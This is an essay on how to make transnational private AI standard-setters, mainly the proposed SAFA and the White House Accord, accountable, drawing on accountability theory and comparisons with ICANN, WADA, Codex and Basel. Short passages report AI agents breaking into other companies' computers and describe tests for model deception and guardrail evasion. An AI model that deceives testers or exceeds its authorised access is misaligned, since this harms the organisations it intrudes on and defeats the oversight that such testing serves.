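# Accountability of transnational private bodies that might set frontier AI safety standards

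## What it means for a private rule-maker to be accountable

A standard-setter is a body that writes rules it expects others to follow, whether or not the rules are law. Governments run some standard-setters. Others are transnational private bodies, which are organisations set up under private law (as companies or foundations, for example) whose rules take effect in many countries. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) are usually classed as transnational private bodies or something close to them. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes food standards, and the Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks, are closer to governments but also have no electorate of their own. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may soon have a standard-setter too. Reports in September 2026 described a plan by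 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

The public does not elect the people who run such bodies, yet their rules can affect outsiders as much as legislation does. Du (2018), in *WTO Regulation of Transnational Private Authority in Global Governance*, argues that private standards in global supply chains can harm trade and welfare in the same way as mandatory government rules. A grower whose beans fail a supermarket chain's private standard loses the sale, just as if a law had forbidden it. Citizens who dislike a law can vote against the government that passed it or go to court, but it is much less clear what the grower can do.

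### Accountability as a relation

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, when a patient complains about an operation, the surgeon answers to a tribunal of her profession, which judges how she operated against professional standards and can suspend her. An arrangement that lacks any of these elements (who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard, and with what consequence) is not accountability, though it may still be useful.

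Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some would settle for reporting, debate and a verdict. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because without them an actor merely provides information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still get a citizen's money back, and bad publicity can end a career. This definition is so broad that almost any private body would count as facing consequences, since almost every organisation dislikes bad publicity.

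Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a relationship that requires standards, information and sanctions. They add that both sides must broadly recognise the standards, and one side's right to judge the other, as legitimate. Invading a country does not hold its government accountable in this sense, although politicians often say it does.

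Accountability also has to come after the conduct it judges. Grant and Keohane contrast impeachment, which meets this condition, with the American president's veto, which stops a bill before it becomes law. A seat on a drafting committee is more like the veto, because it gives influence over a standard before anyone adopts it. Bovens therefore treats consultation and participation as separate from accountability. He also separates transparency from accountability, since a published document may never reach anyone whose job is to examine it.

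It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for a standards body's decisions, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Committees draft the standards and their members come and go, which can result in "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, every member, or each person for their own part. Courts and auditors often choose the organisation because they then do not have to work out who wrote which clause.

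### Answerable to those who gave the power, or to those who live with it

Grant and Keohane's most useful distinction is between two models of who is entitled to judge power-holders. In the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power. In the participation model, they answer to those affected by their decisions. Voters in a national democracy belong to both groups, so an election serves both models. Beyond the state, the people who entrust power and the people affected by its use are no longer the same.

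Grant and Keohane's main illustration is the World Bank. Governments created it and fund it, and the major financial powers control its executive board through weighted votes. Senior officials who badly antagonise the US government lose their posts, and Grant and Keohane give the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz as an example. On the delegation model, the Bank is therefore accountable. Campaigners who call it unaccountable mean that it does not answer to the poor people affected by its projects. Both views can be right because they refer to different forums.

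If companies establish a private standard-setter, fund it and appoint its board, then under the delegation model it is accountable to those companies, which may be the same firms its rules are supposed to restrain. It could be fully accountable in this sense even if the public had no power over it.

The participation model has its own problem, which is how to limit who takes part. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected gave people a right to take part, everyone who buys petrol could claim a place in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. The same objection applies to AI safety standards, since a failure could harm people who have never used the AI model involved. Grant and Keohane suggest narrower groups for particular cases, such as those subject to a rule or the public of one region, along with chances to comment on drafts, but they do not claim to have found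 a general test for who should be included.

They also rate intergovernmental organisations as strongly constrained by existing arrangements, informal networks of regulators as weakly constrained, and firms as somewhere in between, with famous brands more exposed than anonymous suppliers. They report one finding that doesn't fit this ranking well. In 2003 the One World Trust, a British research charity, scored eighteen intergovernmental organisations, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) on eight criteria and found no significant difference between the three types. However, its criteria, such as complaint mechanisms, consultation and access to information, mostly record which arrangements an organisation has, not whether they ever constrain it.

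### Global administrative law and the basic procedures

Within a country, administrative law governs how public agencies make decisions, including whom they must hear, what they must explain and who can overturn them. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, argued that a similar body of law was forming around global regulators. They use "global administrative law" to mean the mechanisms, principles and practices that affect these regulators' accountability, especially through transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and review. Many of the procedures they describe were voluntary, so calling them "law" is somewhat optimistic.

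"The Emergence of Global Administrative Law" (2005) cautiously includes private bodies among global regulators. National law usually treats a private association as a club unless the state has expressly given it public power. At the global level, where public institutions are scarce, such an association may be the most powerful regulator in its field. The article sorts global regulators into five types, from treaty organisations to purely private bodies, and acknowledges that the types overlap. For example, it lists the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) as private, while one of its three authors later listed WADA as a public-private hybrid. The article also rejects an older defence of global regulators, that they answer to states and states answer to voters, arguing that some of them have too much discretion for this to hold.

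Participation means the rules on who may sit, speak, comment and vote when a body makes a standard. A town council planning to close a street to cars may let shopkeepers speak at the meeting, but only councillors vote. Much of the argument about global standard-setters concerns people who may speak but not vote. In 2005 Kingsbury and colleagues found that outsiders had rights to take part in rule-making in only a limited number of fields.

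Reason-giving is a duty to publish the evidence and argument for a decision and to answer objections. An insurer that refuses a claim for storm damage, for instance, writes to tell the householder which clause applies and why the damage falls outside it. Global bodies were more willing to give reasons for decisions about one person, such as an athlete facing a doping ban, than for general rules. Kingsbury and colleagues found no settled practice of giving reasons for rules, although the Basel Committee and a few others gave them.

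Review means that someone independent of the decision-makers examines a decision and has the power to fault or undo it. For example, a pupil who doubts an exam grade can ask for a second examiner to re-mark the paper. Review is routine in domestic law, but the 2005 survey found it patchy elsewhere. The UN Security Council could freeze a person's assets but had set up no independent body to scrutinise its sanctions decisions.

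These procedures can bind even a powerful state. The United States had restricted shrimp imports to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) faulted the United States for giving exporting countries no "formal opportunity to be heard", and required it to provide one. But a government can hear the exporters' objections and still keep its rule.

A public backstop is a government authority or court that can approve, correct or replace what a private body does. If a homeowners' association fines a resident for the colour of her fence, a court may be able to cancel the fine. The backstop can also be indirect. Bovens observes that many auditors and ombudsmen have little power to compel anyone but report to a minister or parliament that can, and he calls this accountability "in the shadow of hierarchy". Self-regulatory organisations, which an industry funds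 to make and enforce rules for its own members, often have a similar backstop, usually a public agency above them.

Capture is a persistent shift in a regulator's decisions towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. It can happen without a bribe or even a conscious choice. For example, a restaurant inspector who hopes for a job with the chain he inspects may start to overlook a dirty kitchen. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* (Wouters, 2023) describes how people move between jobs at companies and in government delegations at international organisations, and how those organisations increasingly depend on private money.

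He also cites a warning from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that those with the resources to exert influence can capture the consultation itself. His own example is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which some 900 companies, universities and other organisations take part alongside 193 states. The Chinese firm Huawei has reportedly submitted about 2,000 proposals to its study groups. In December 2020 around 100 Chinese participants attended a single meeting on a plan for a new internet protocol, backed by Huawei and the Chinese industry ministry. The plan failed to reach consensus because the United States, EU member states and others opposed it. Open participation had favoured those who could afford to send delegates, and it took other well-resourced delegations to stop the proposal.

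### Accountability proper and softer pressure

*Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (Stewart 2014) examines why outsiders fare badly. Stewart defines "disregard" as a systematic tendency of global regulators to give more weight to powerful states and well-organised economic interests than to weakly organised groups and vulnerable individuals. It appears in single decisions, such as patent rules that neglect poor countries' need for medicines, and in the overall pattern of regulation, which has strong regimes for trade and investment but weak ones for social and environmental protection.

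Stewart distinguishes three ways of getting a regulator's attention. Decision rules determine who votes. Accountability mechanisms let an identifiable person demand an account, judge it and obtain a remedy. He classes everything else, including transparency, comment procedures, reason-giving, reputation and market pressure, as measures that promote regard. These make a body more responsive but give nobody the right to call a decision-maker to account. Stewart disagrees here with Grant and Keohane, who count market, peer and reputational pressure as accountability.

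His stricter list consists of electoral, hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability. The first four follow from a grant of power or money, so they mostly serve members and funders, but anyone whose rights a body has infringed may be able to use legal accountability. Private bodies are easier to sue than treaty organisations, which typically claim immunity in national courts. A private regulator can face claims for damages under contract, tort or competition law. But a claimant needs a legal right to assert, and someone with only a general worry that a safety standard is too weak may not have one.

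Stewart thinks softer measures, such as transparency, opportunities to comment and giving reasons, can be powerful, especially in combination. School inspections in Britain and the Netherlands provide some evidence for this. Inspectors publish reports on individual schools, and although Bovens found little sign that many parents act on them, head teachers increasingly feel obliged to account for themselves in public. This evidence is only suggestive for private standard-setters, because the school reports come from a public inspectorate.

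### Whether procedure changes anything

Kingsbury and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to this approach. Describing global regulation as administration, and giving it proper procedures, may stabilise it and make it look legitimate while the same parties stay in charge. Suppose a standard-setter invites comments, publishes a long reply and adopts the draft its founders wanted all along. Outsiders have gained nothing in substance, and they may even be worse off, because the body can now point to its consultation when a legislator proposes to step in. Procedure can also serve insiders directly. Stewart notes that political economists see it as a way for founders to control a body's staff.

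The reply is that procedure makes people harder to ignore. Advance notice gives opponents time to organise. Comments put their objection on record, and a duty to give reasons obliges the body to answer it publicly, though perhaps badly. A reviewer can then compare the answer with the record. Stewart adds that fixed procedures limit what powerful founders can dictate in a particular case, since the body has to follow its own rules until it changes them through the regular process. Kingsbury and colleagues argue more broadly that calling these bodies administrators gives critics a platform, because people can then see which ordinary safeguards are missing.

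The reply seems right as far as it goes, but the burden it relies on may be very small. Where nobody independent can undo a decision, a bad answer to a good objection causes some embarrassment, which a wealthy member may gladly accept. Grant and Keohane concede that those who want to hold the powerful to account need power themselves, and they regard sanctions as the weak point of the whole system. We therefore need to check the record to see how much a given procedure burdens a given member.

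One test that suits that record is whether the procedure ever made a powerful party accept a result it had resisted. A powerful party is a state, company or member that the body depends on for money, cooperation or enforcement. Its resistance must be visible beforehand, the result must stand, and the procedure must have caused that result. The defeat of the Chinese internet proposal fails the test because rival governments blocked it, which Grant and Keohane would call a negotiation constraint. The shrimp ruling passes the test for the duty to give exporters a hearing, but leaves open whether they could sell more shrimp.

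The test will miss some effects. Bovens, like Grant and Keohane, stresses that people adjust their conduct in advance when they expect a bad verdict, and a company that drops a weak proposal for fear of review leaves little trace. An empty record is therefore weak evidence against a young body, but somewhat stronger evidence against one that has spent decades in dispute with rich members. Constraints are also not always good. After the World Bank was criticized for its big dams, Grant and Keohane expected it to avoid building any more, including some that would have helped.

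## The bodies that might set frontier AI safety standards

As of early December 2026, no single body writes safety standards that frontier AI developers follow in every country. Several groups want to write such standards or already do a small part of the work. SAFA, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, is the closest to a private standard-setter. It grew out of a proposal for a body supervised by the US government, but the plan no longer includes that supervision.

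### Voluntary tests and a sudden freeze

The US government already tests some models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before and after release. Developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block.

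In June President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. An earlier outline had said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final order prohibits licensing or preclearance, so a developer could decline to give access without breaking any rule.

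The same month, however, the administration used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks to get them released, with no established rules to follow (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to offer its next model only to government-vetted partners until further talks and testing cleared a public release. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. This episode explains why AI companies began asking for a regulator, since a standing body with known tests would at least be predictable.

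### Hassabis's framework

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA. FINRA is the industry-funded organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The body would first choose a set of capability benchmarks to decide which models to cover. Any model that scored high enough would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer released it openly. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

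Developers would then share each frontier-class model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety guardrails. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the US market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

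Hassabis expects the developers to help design the tests at first. Later the body should build its own tests and keep them secret from the developers, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer. He suggests revising the tests about every three months. Most of the body's funding would come from the industry, since it would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

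In his essay, Hassabis says only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview with Axios, he described a board with an independent majority, where industry and government would also have seats. That would protect against capture, but it depends on who appoints the independent members, which he does not discuss. He also does not say who would decide that the tests had proved effective, a decision that would turn a voluntary scheme into a condition of doing business in the United States. He does not explain how a developer could appeal against a failed test, or how anyone else could object to a pass.

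Leaders of the companies that the proposal would regulate mostly welcomed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured a stricter approach, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. The lab leaders nevertheless agreed that the United States should set the terms for a body with international reach (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), and none of them proposed giving the rest of the world a vote.

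### The supervised version stalls

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or how the SEC would oversee AI companies. The SEC mainly deals with securities markets, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public.

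Even this version gave the industry a large part in writing the rules. People who described it to reporters said it would let AI companies and Wall Street firms, which were worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, help set safety standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July, argued that the success of such a body would depend on design choices that officials and companies were then making.

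The public had little chance to follow those choices. On 4 August the White House went through its framework for vetting frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) then called for its release, arguing that Congress needed to see the document while considering AI legislation. The coalition had a good point, because outsiders cannot judge whether a government applies its tests fairly without knowing what the tests are.

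By late August the plan had stalled. Officials had drafted an executive order creating a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI companies and circulated it within the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft did not win enough support there. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two explanations are compatible, since the two men may have persuaded officials not to support the draft.

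The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further, according to 李. SAFA would have no government oversight, but the three companies had earlier asked for a supervised body, which two other large companies had helped to prevent.

### What SAFA would do

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body's name and most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information nine days later. Its article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

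The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports in *谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* that SAFA's standards would be voluntary. According to 李, SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing safety commitments, and certify independent auditors.

Certifying auditors may be the most powerful of these functions. An auditor who needs SAFA's approval to work has a reason not to upset the companies behind SAFA, much as a building inspector would if property developers issued inspectors' licences. Rules on incident reports could be almost as important. A company whose model breaks into another firm's computers during a test might have to tell the victim, the government, the other developers or the public, and the choice determines who can hold the company to account. It isn't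 clear from the published accounts which of these recipients SAFA has in mind.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want more testing in addition to CAISI's. How the two would divide the work is also undecided. It is unclear whose result would count if SAFA passed a model and CAISI found a serious danger in it.

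Membership is also undecided. The planners expect Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round of evaluations, although their models could come under SAFA's standards later if they became capable enough. SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding whether they had, so a developer could be subject to a threshold that its competitors wrote before it had any say.

The working group has discussed several well-known people for the senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI research non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 李 notes that the group had not approached everyone on the list.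 Several of these people have reputations that do not depend on the three companies, but experts with no ties to the field are hard to find, as Christiano's two posts show. A rule on who can dismiss the chief executive is also a stronger safeguard than the chief executive's reputation.

SAFA's biggest gap is enforcement. Stan reports that the companies based SAFA on FINRA but have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. FINRA's authority comes from the SEC, and Hassabis's framework would eventually have closed the US market to models that failed. SAFA has no such authority behind it. Unless governments or large customers start requiring its approval, SAFA could do no more than criticise or expel a developer.

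### The White House Accord

On 29 September, days after the SAFA report, Trump and the heads of the leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed the regulator.

The pact is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company promises strong internal controls and an independent external auditor to check that they work. A committee of its board evaluates the reports from its internal and external auditors. The companies also said they would try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems or gaining access in ways the companies had not intended, according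 to The Straits Times (2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, as the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) suggests. The text allows for lawmakers to turn its steps into law later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement. Amodei described the Accord as only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

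The Accord does create a kind of accountability in Bovens's sense, because a company's safety staff answer to its board, and the board can dismiss the people responsible. But directors usually have to look after the company's shareholders. If an audit found a model too dangerous to release and a delay would cost billions, the people with the most to lose from the delay would decide whether to release it.

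The government has since added deadlines. In early December the White House AI task force met the six companies, which agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Hiring the auditors first is odd, because an auditor normally needs a standard to audit against. It may also cause trouble for SAFA, because if SAFA launches in 2027, the companies will have chosen their auditors before it can certify any.

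It is also unclear how independent the president would be as an overseer, which matters to anyone who counts the White House as a public backstop. The Straits Times reported that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Brockman and his wife gave it 25 million dollars. This doesn't prove that donations shaped the Accord, and the administration had shown in June that it was willing to freeze a company's models.

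### Governments and older organisations

Other governments have asked for broader oversight. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union, by the count in Stan's article on SAFA, issued the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asked for international oversight. Speaking at the UN Security Council a day later, Altman said his company would slow down, and he asked for standards at both the national and the international level. The Straits Times also carried reports that Singapore had proposed a UN convention on AI safety and that developing countries wanted more say in the future of AI. None of these countries is reported to have a role in SAFA, although its standards could affect the models their citizens use.

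Both governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November. This is a practical way to involve the firms that understand the technology. However, when regulators and the companies they regulate sign the same promise, it can be hard to tell which of them is supposed to judge the other if someone breaks it.

The Frontier Model Forum is an older industry body. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is funded by its members, publishes reports on safety practices and helps members share information about threats, but it cannot stop a member from releasing a model. 李 describes SAFA as an attempt to build a body with more power to act, which would take part directly in testing and evaluation. Three of the Forum's four founders are now planning SAFA, which suggests that they think the Forum is not enough.

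The formal standards organisations have much clearer procedures. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private associations of national standards bodies, one per country. They run a joint committee on AI, and companies take part by sending experts through their national body. A draft normally becomes an international standard if two-thirds of the countries active on the committee approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. An American company cannot outvote everyone else, but it can send more experts to the drafting meetings than a small country can afford to send.

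The joint committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, such as who is responsible for risks and what records they keep. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation follows it. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back. ISO standards usually take about three years to write, so a committee that started work on frontier AI in early 2024 would finish around early 2027, when the models it first considered would be out of date.

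### Whether the industry should lead

Supporters of an industry-led body usually begin by citing the industry's expertise. The leading developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, and they have the computing power to test them. The working group's doubts about CAISI's resources support this argument. But the argument is mainly a reason for the industry to provide money and staff. A government could fund a public tester by charging developers a fee, and the companies' lack of control would not make the tester less expert.

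Speed is a better argument for a private body. Hassabis wants to revise the tests every few months, which few legislatures could do, and Congress made little progress on AI before the November elections. Such a body can also change a bad test without waiting for a new law. But SAFA's timetable has been slower than its supporters hoped. In July Hassabis wanted a body working before the end of the year, while the September plan allowed for a launch in 2027.

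A private body can also operate across borders more easily, because a company can join it without its government signing a treaty. This seems to me the weakest of SAFA's three arguments. Hassabis's framework could reach foreign developers because they would have to pass its tests to enter the US market, and only a government can impose that condition. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal described as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. SAFA could publish a standard for such a model, but Moonshot would not have to follow it.

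Critics worry most about who would write the rules. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these labs, so Gomez has his own reasons to object, but his argument doesn't depend on them. Some people in the industry also fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for open-model developers to take part in setting standards.

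The proposed slowdown shows why the same power can look like a safety measure or a cartel. If the three companies agreed to delay their next models for six months, the public might gain time to prepare for new dangers, but the companies would also save money and face less competition from one another. Such agreements between competitors can raise antitrust problems. Outsiders would need to see the evidence for the delay to tell whether it served to protect the public or to limit competition.

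Other critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also spoke against leaving regulation to the labs. Recent events support their doubts. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On the day of the Accord, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If that report is right, someone inside the company saw the problem in time, and more internal controls would have helped only if somebody could make the executives listen.

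A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. SAFA could reassure the public without making any model safer, and that could reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

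An industry body could still be useful. Even a voluntary standard could help a careful developer find a danger it had missed, and common rules for incident reports would make it easier to compare companies. The arguments for industry leadership support using the companies' knowledge and money, but they don't justify leaving out an independent person or public authority who can overrule the companies.

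### What is settled, reported and missing

The table compares SAFA with the Accord. It marks an arrangement "settled" if the companies or the White House have announced it, "reported" if the information comes from unnamed people, and "missing" if the published accounts don't describe one.

| Feature | SAFA | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Settled: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on it. Missing: rules for other members | Settled: six companies |
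| Who decides | Reported: candidates for senior posts. Missing: board seats and voting rules | Settled: a board committee in each company. Trump has only suggested a wider committee |
| Funding | Missing, although Hassabis expected most of it to come from industry | Missing: any shared budget |
| Reason-giving | Missing: any duty to publish evidence or answer comments | Missing: any duty to publish audit reports |
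| Review | Reported: certification of auditors. Missing: appeals against SAFA's own decisions | Settled: external auditors by 31 December. Missing: anyone outside a company who can overrule its board |
| Consequences | Missing: enforcement powers | Settled: no penalties |
| Public backstop | Reported: no government oversight, and no agreed division of work with CAISI | Settled: meetings with a White House task force. Legislation is only a possibility |
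| Protection against capture | Missing: any commitment to the independent majority that Hassabis proposed | Missing: rules on how companies choose their auditors |

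## How ICANN, WADA, Codex and Basel are built and how their standards come to bind

SAFA has no settled way to make developers follow its standards. ICANN, WADA, the Codex Alimentarius Commission and the Basel Committee began with much the same problem, since none of them can pass laws. Their standards gained force because those who ignored them could lose something they needed, such as a place in the internet's directory or entry to the Olympic Games.

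### Two private bodies and two public ones

ICANN's *Articles of Incorporation of Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (1998) make it a California nonprofit public benefit corporation, which may not operate for anyone's private gain. A board of directors runs it and usually decides by majority vote. ICANN has no members in the legal sense, so people who attend its meetings or comment on its policies do not gain a member's rights to vote, inspect the books or sue. In 1998 ICANN considered creating a worldwide membership with elections, according to BTW Media's *ICANN's articles without members*.

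ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) disclaim any "governmentally authorized regulatory authority". They also forbid ICANN to compete with businesses its policies affect. SAFA's planners have announced no similar separation.

The International Olympic Committee set up WADA in 1999 as a foundation under Swiss private law. A foundation has a purpose, assets and a board, but no members or shareholders. About half the members of WADA's Foundation Board come from sport and half from governments, and a few are independent. LawInSport's *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations* reports that the board approved a set of governance reforms by 33 votes to one, but the Swiss authorities still had to approve the new statutes. Switzerland therefore has a formal check on WADA's statutes that other governments lack.

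Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), created Codex in the early 1960s. Its members are the governments of nearly every country. Specialist committees draft the food standards, and the member governments adopt them at meetings of the full Commission.

The central bank governors of a group of rich countries founded the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of a German bank caused losses abroad. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, and they decide by consensus. No treaty created the committee, and under its charter its decisions have no legal force.

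ICANN is private and WADA is partly private. Codex and Basel are public, but they are still useful comparisons for AI because states and firms follow their texts even though these are formally voluntary, as SAFA's would be. They also help to separate the problems of private power from the problems any global rule-maker has, since a small country or an ordinary consumer can have trouble being heard at a public body too.

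### ICANN's directory and its chain of contracts

The domain name system turns names that people can remember into the numbers that computers need. The root zone file, at the top of the system, lists the top-level domains (endings such as .com and .org) and the computers that hold their records. The American company Verisign updates this file on ICANN's instructions, and the other root operators copy it (Murphy 2024, *Verisign gets eight more years running the root*). A company that wants to run a new ending needs an entry in the file, because without one almost no computers will find the sites that use that ending. Anyone may start a rival directory, but it would be of little use until most of the internet switched to it.

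ICANN grants entries by contract. Under its *Registry Agreement* (2026), the company that runs a domain ending, known as a registry, receives it for ten years. In return, the registry promises to follow ICANN's "consensus policies", including future ones, but only on certain topics and only if ICANN adopts them by the agreed procedure. With few exceptions, the registry must also sell names through registrars, the retailers that ICANN has accredited.

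Registrars sign a separate contract with ICANN. They too must follow consensus policies, and ICANN's *Accredited Registrars* requires them to pass these policies on to any resellers. They must also include certain terms in their agreement with every customer. For example, a baker who registers a domain name for her shop has never dealt with ICANN, but she has agreed that she may lose the name if a company with a similar trademark complains and a panel under ICANN's dispute policy decides against her.

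The baker has few rights in return. ICANN's *Non-Lawyers' Guide to the May 2009 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* points out that only ICANN and the registrar can sue over a breach of that agreement. If the registrar breaks a promise to ICANN about how to treat customers, the baker has to rely on ICANN to enforce it.

Registries are better placed to challenge ICANN. ICANN can audit them up to twice a year, and more often if they fail two audits in a row. If a registry does not correct a serious breach within 30 days of being told about it, ICANN can give notice to end the contract. But the registry can ask for mediation and then arbitration, in which ICANN has to prove its case.

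ICANN has much less power over states. Operators of country domain endings such as .de and .uk can set their own rules for registrars, without ICANN's accreditation. A government can also block an ending inside its territory. The registry then loses its visitors in that country, and its agreement with ICANN frees ICANN from liability and gives the registry no remedy.

### The end of American stewardship in 2016

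ICANN's control of the root began with the US government's permission. *Transnational Institution Building as Public-Private Interaction* (Botzem and Hofmann 2008) describes how one engineer, Jon Postel, handed out addresses and top-level domains on the early internet because his colleagues trusted him. This stopped working in the 1990s, when names became valuable and trademark owners began to claim them. The engineers proposed a new system, but the US government objected and in 1997 took charge of the negotiations, which led to the creation of ICANN in 1998.

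The US government kept a contract with ICANN for the "IANA functions", technical tasks that included processing changes to the root zone. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, checked that ICANN had followed the agreed procedures for each change and then authorised Verisign to make it. NTIA's head told senators that this role was "largely clerical" and involved no discretion (Strickling, 2016, *Testimony of The Honorable Lawrence E. Strickling*). The government could not reject ICANN's budget or remove a director.

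Strickling was defending the decision to give up the role, so he had a reason to play it down. The contract probably gave the US government more influence than he suggested. NTIA had put it out to competitive tender in 2012, so ICANN could in principle have lost the work. That gave ICANN a reason to keep NTIA happy, even if NTIA only checked paperwork.

The privatisation was meant to be completed within two years of ICANN's creation, but it took eighteen years. In March 2014 NTIA asked for a transition plan and ruled out any government-led replacement. By Strickling's count, participants spent more than 26,000 working hours on the proposal and held over 600 meetings and calls. Opponents asked a federal court in Texas to stop the transition, but it refused, according to NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016).

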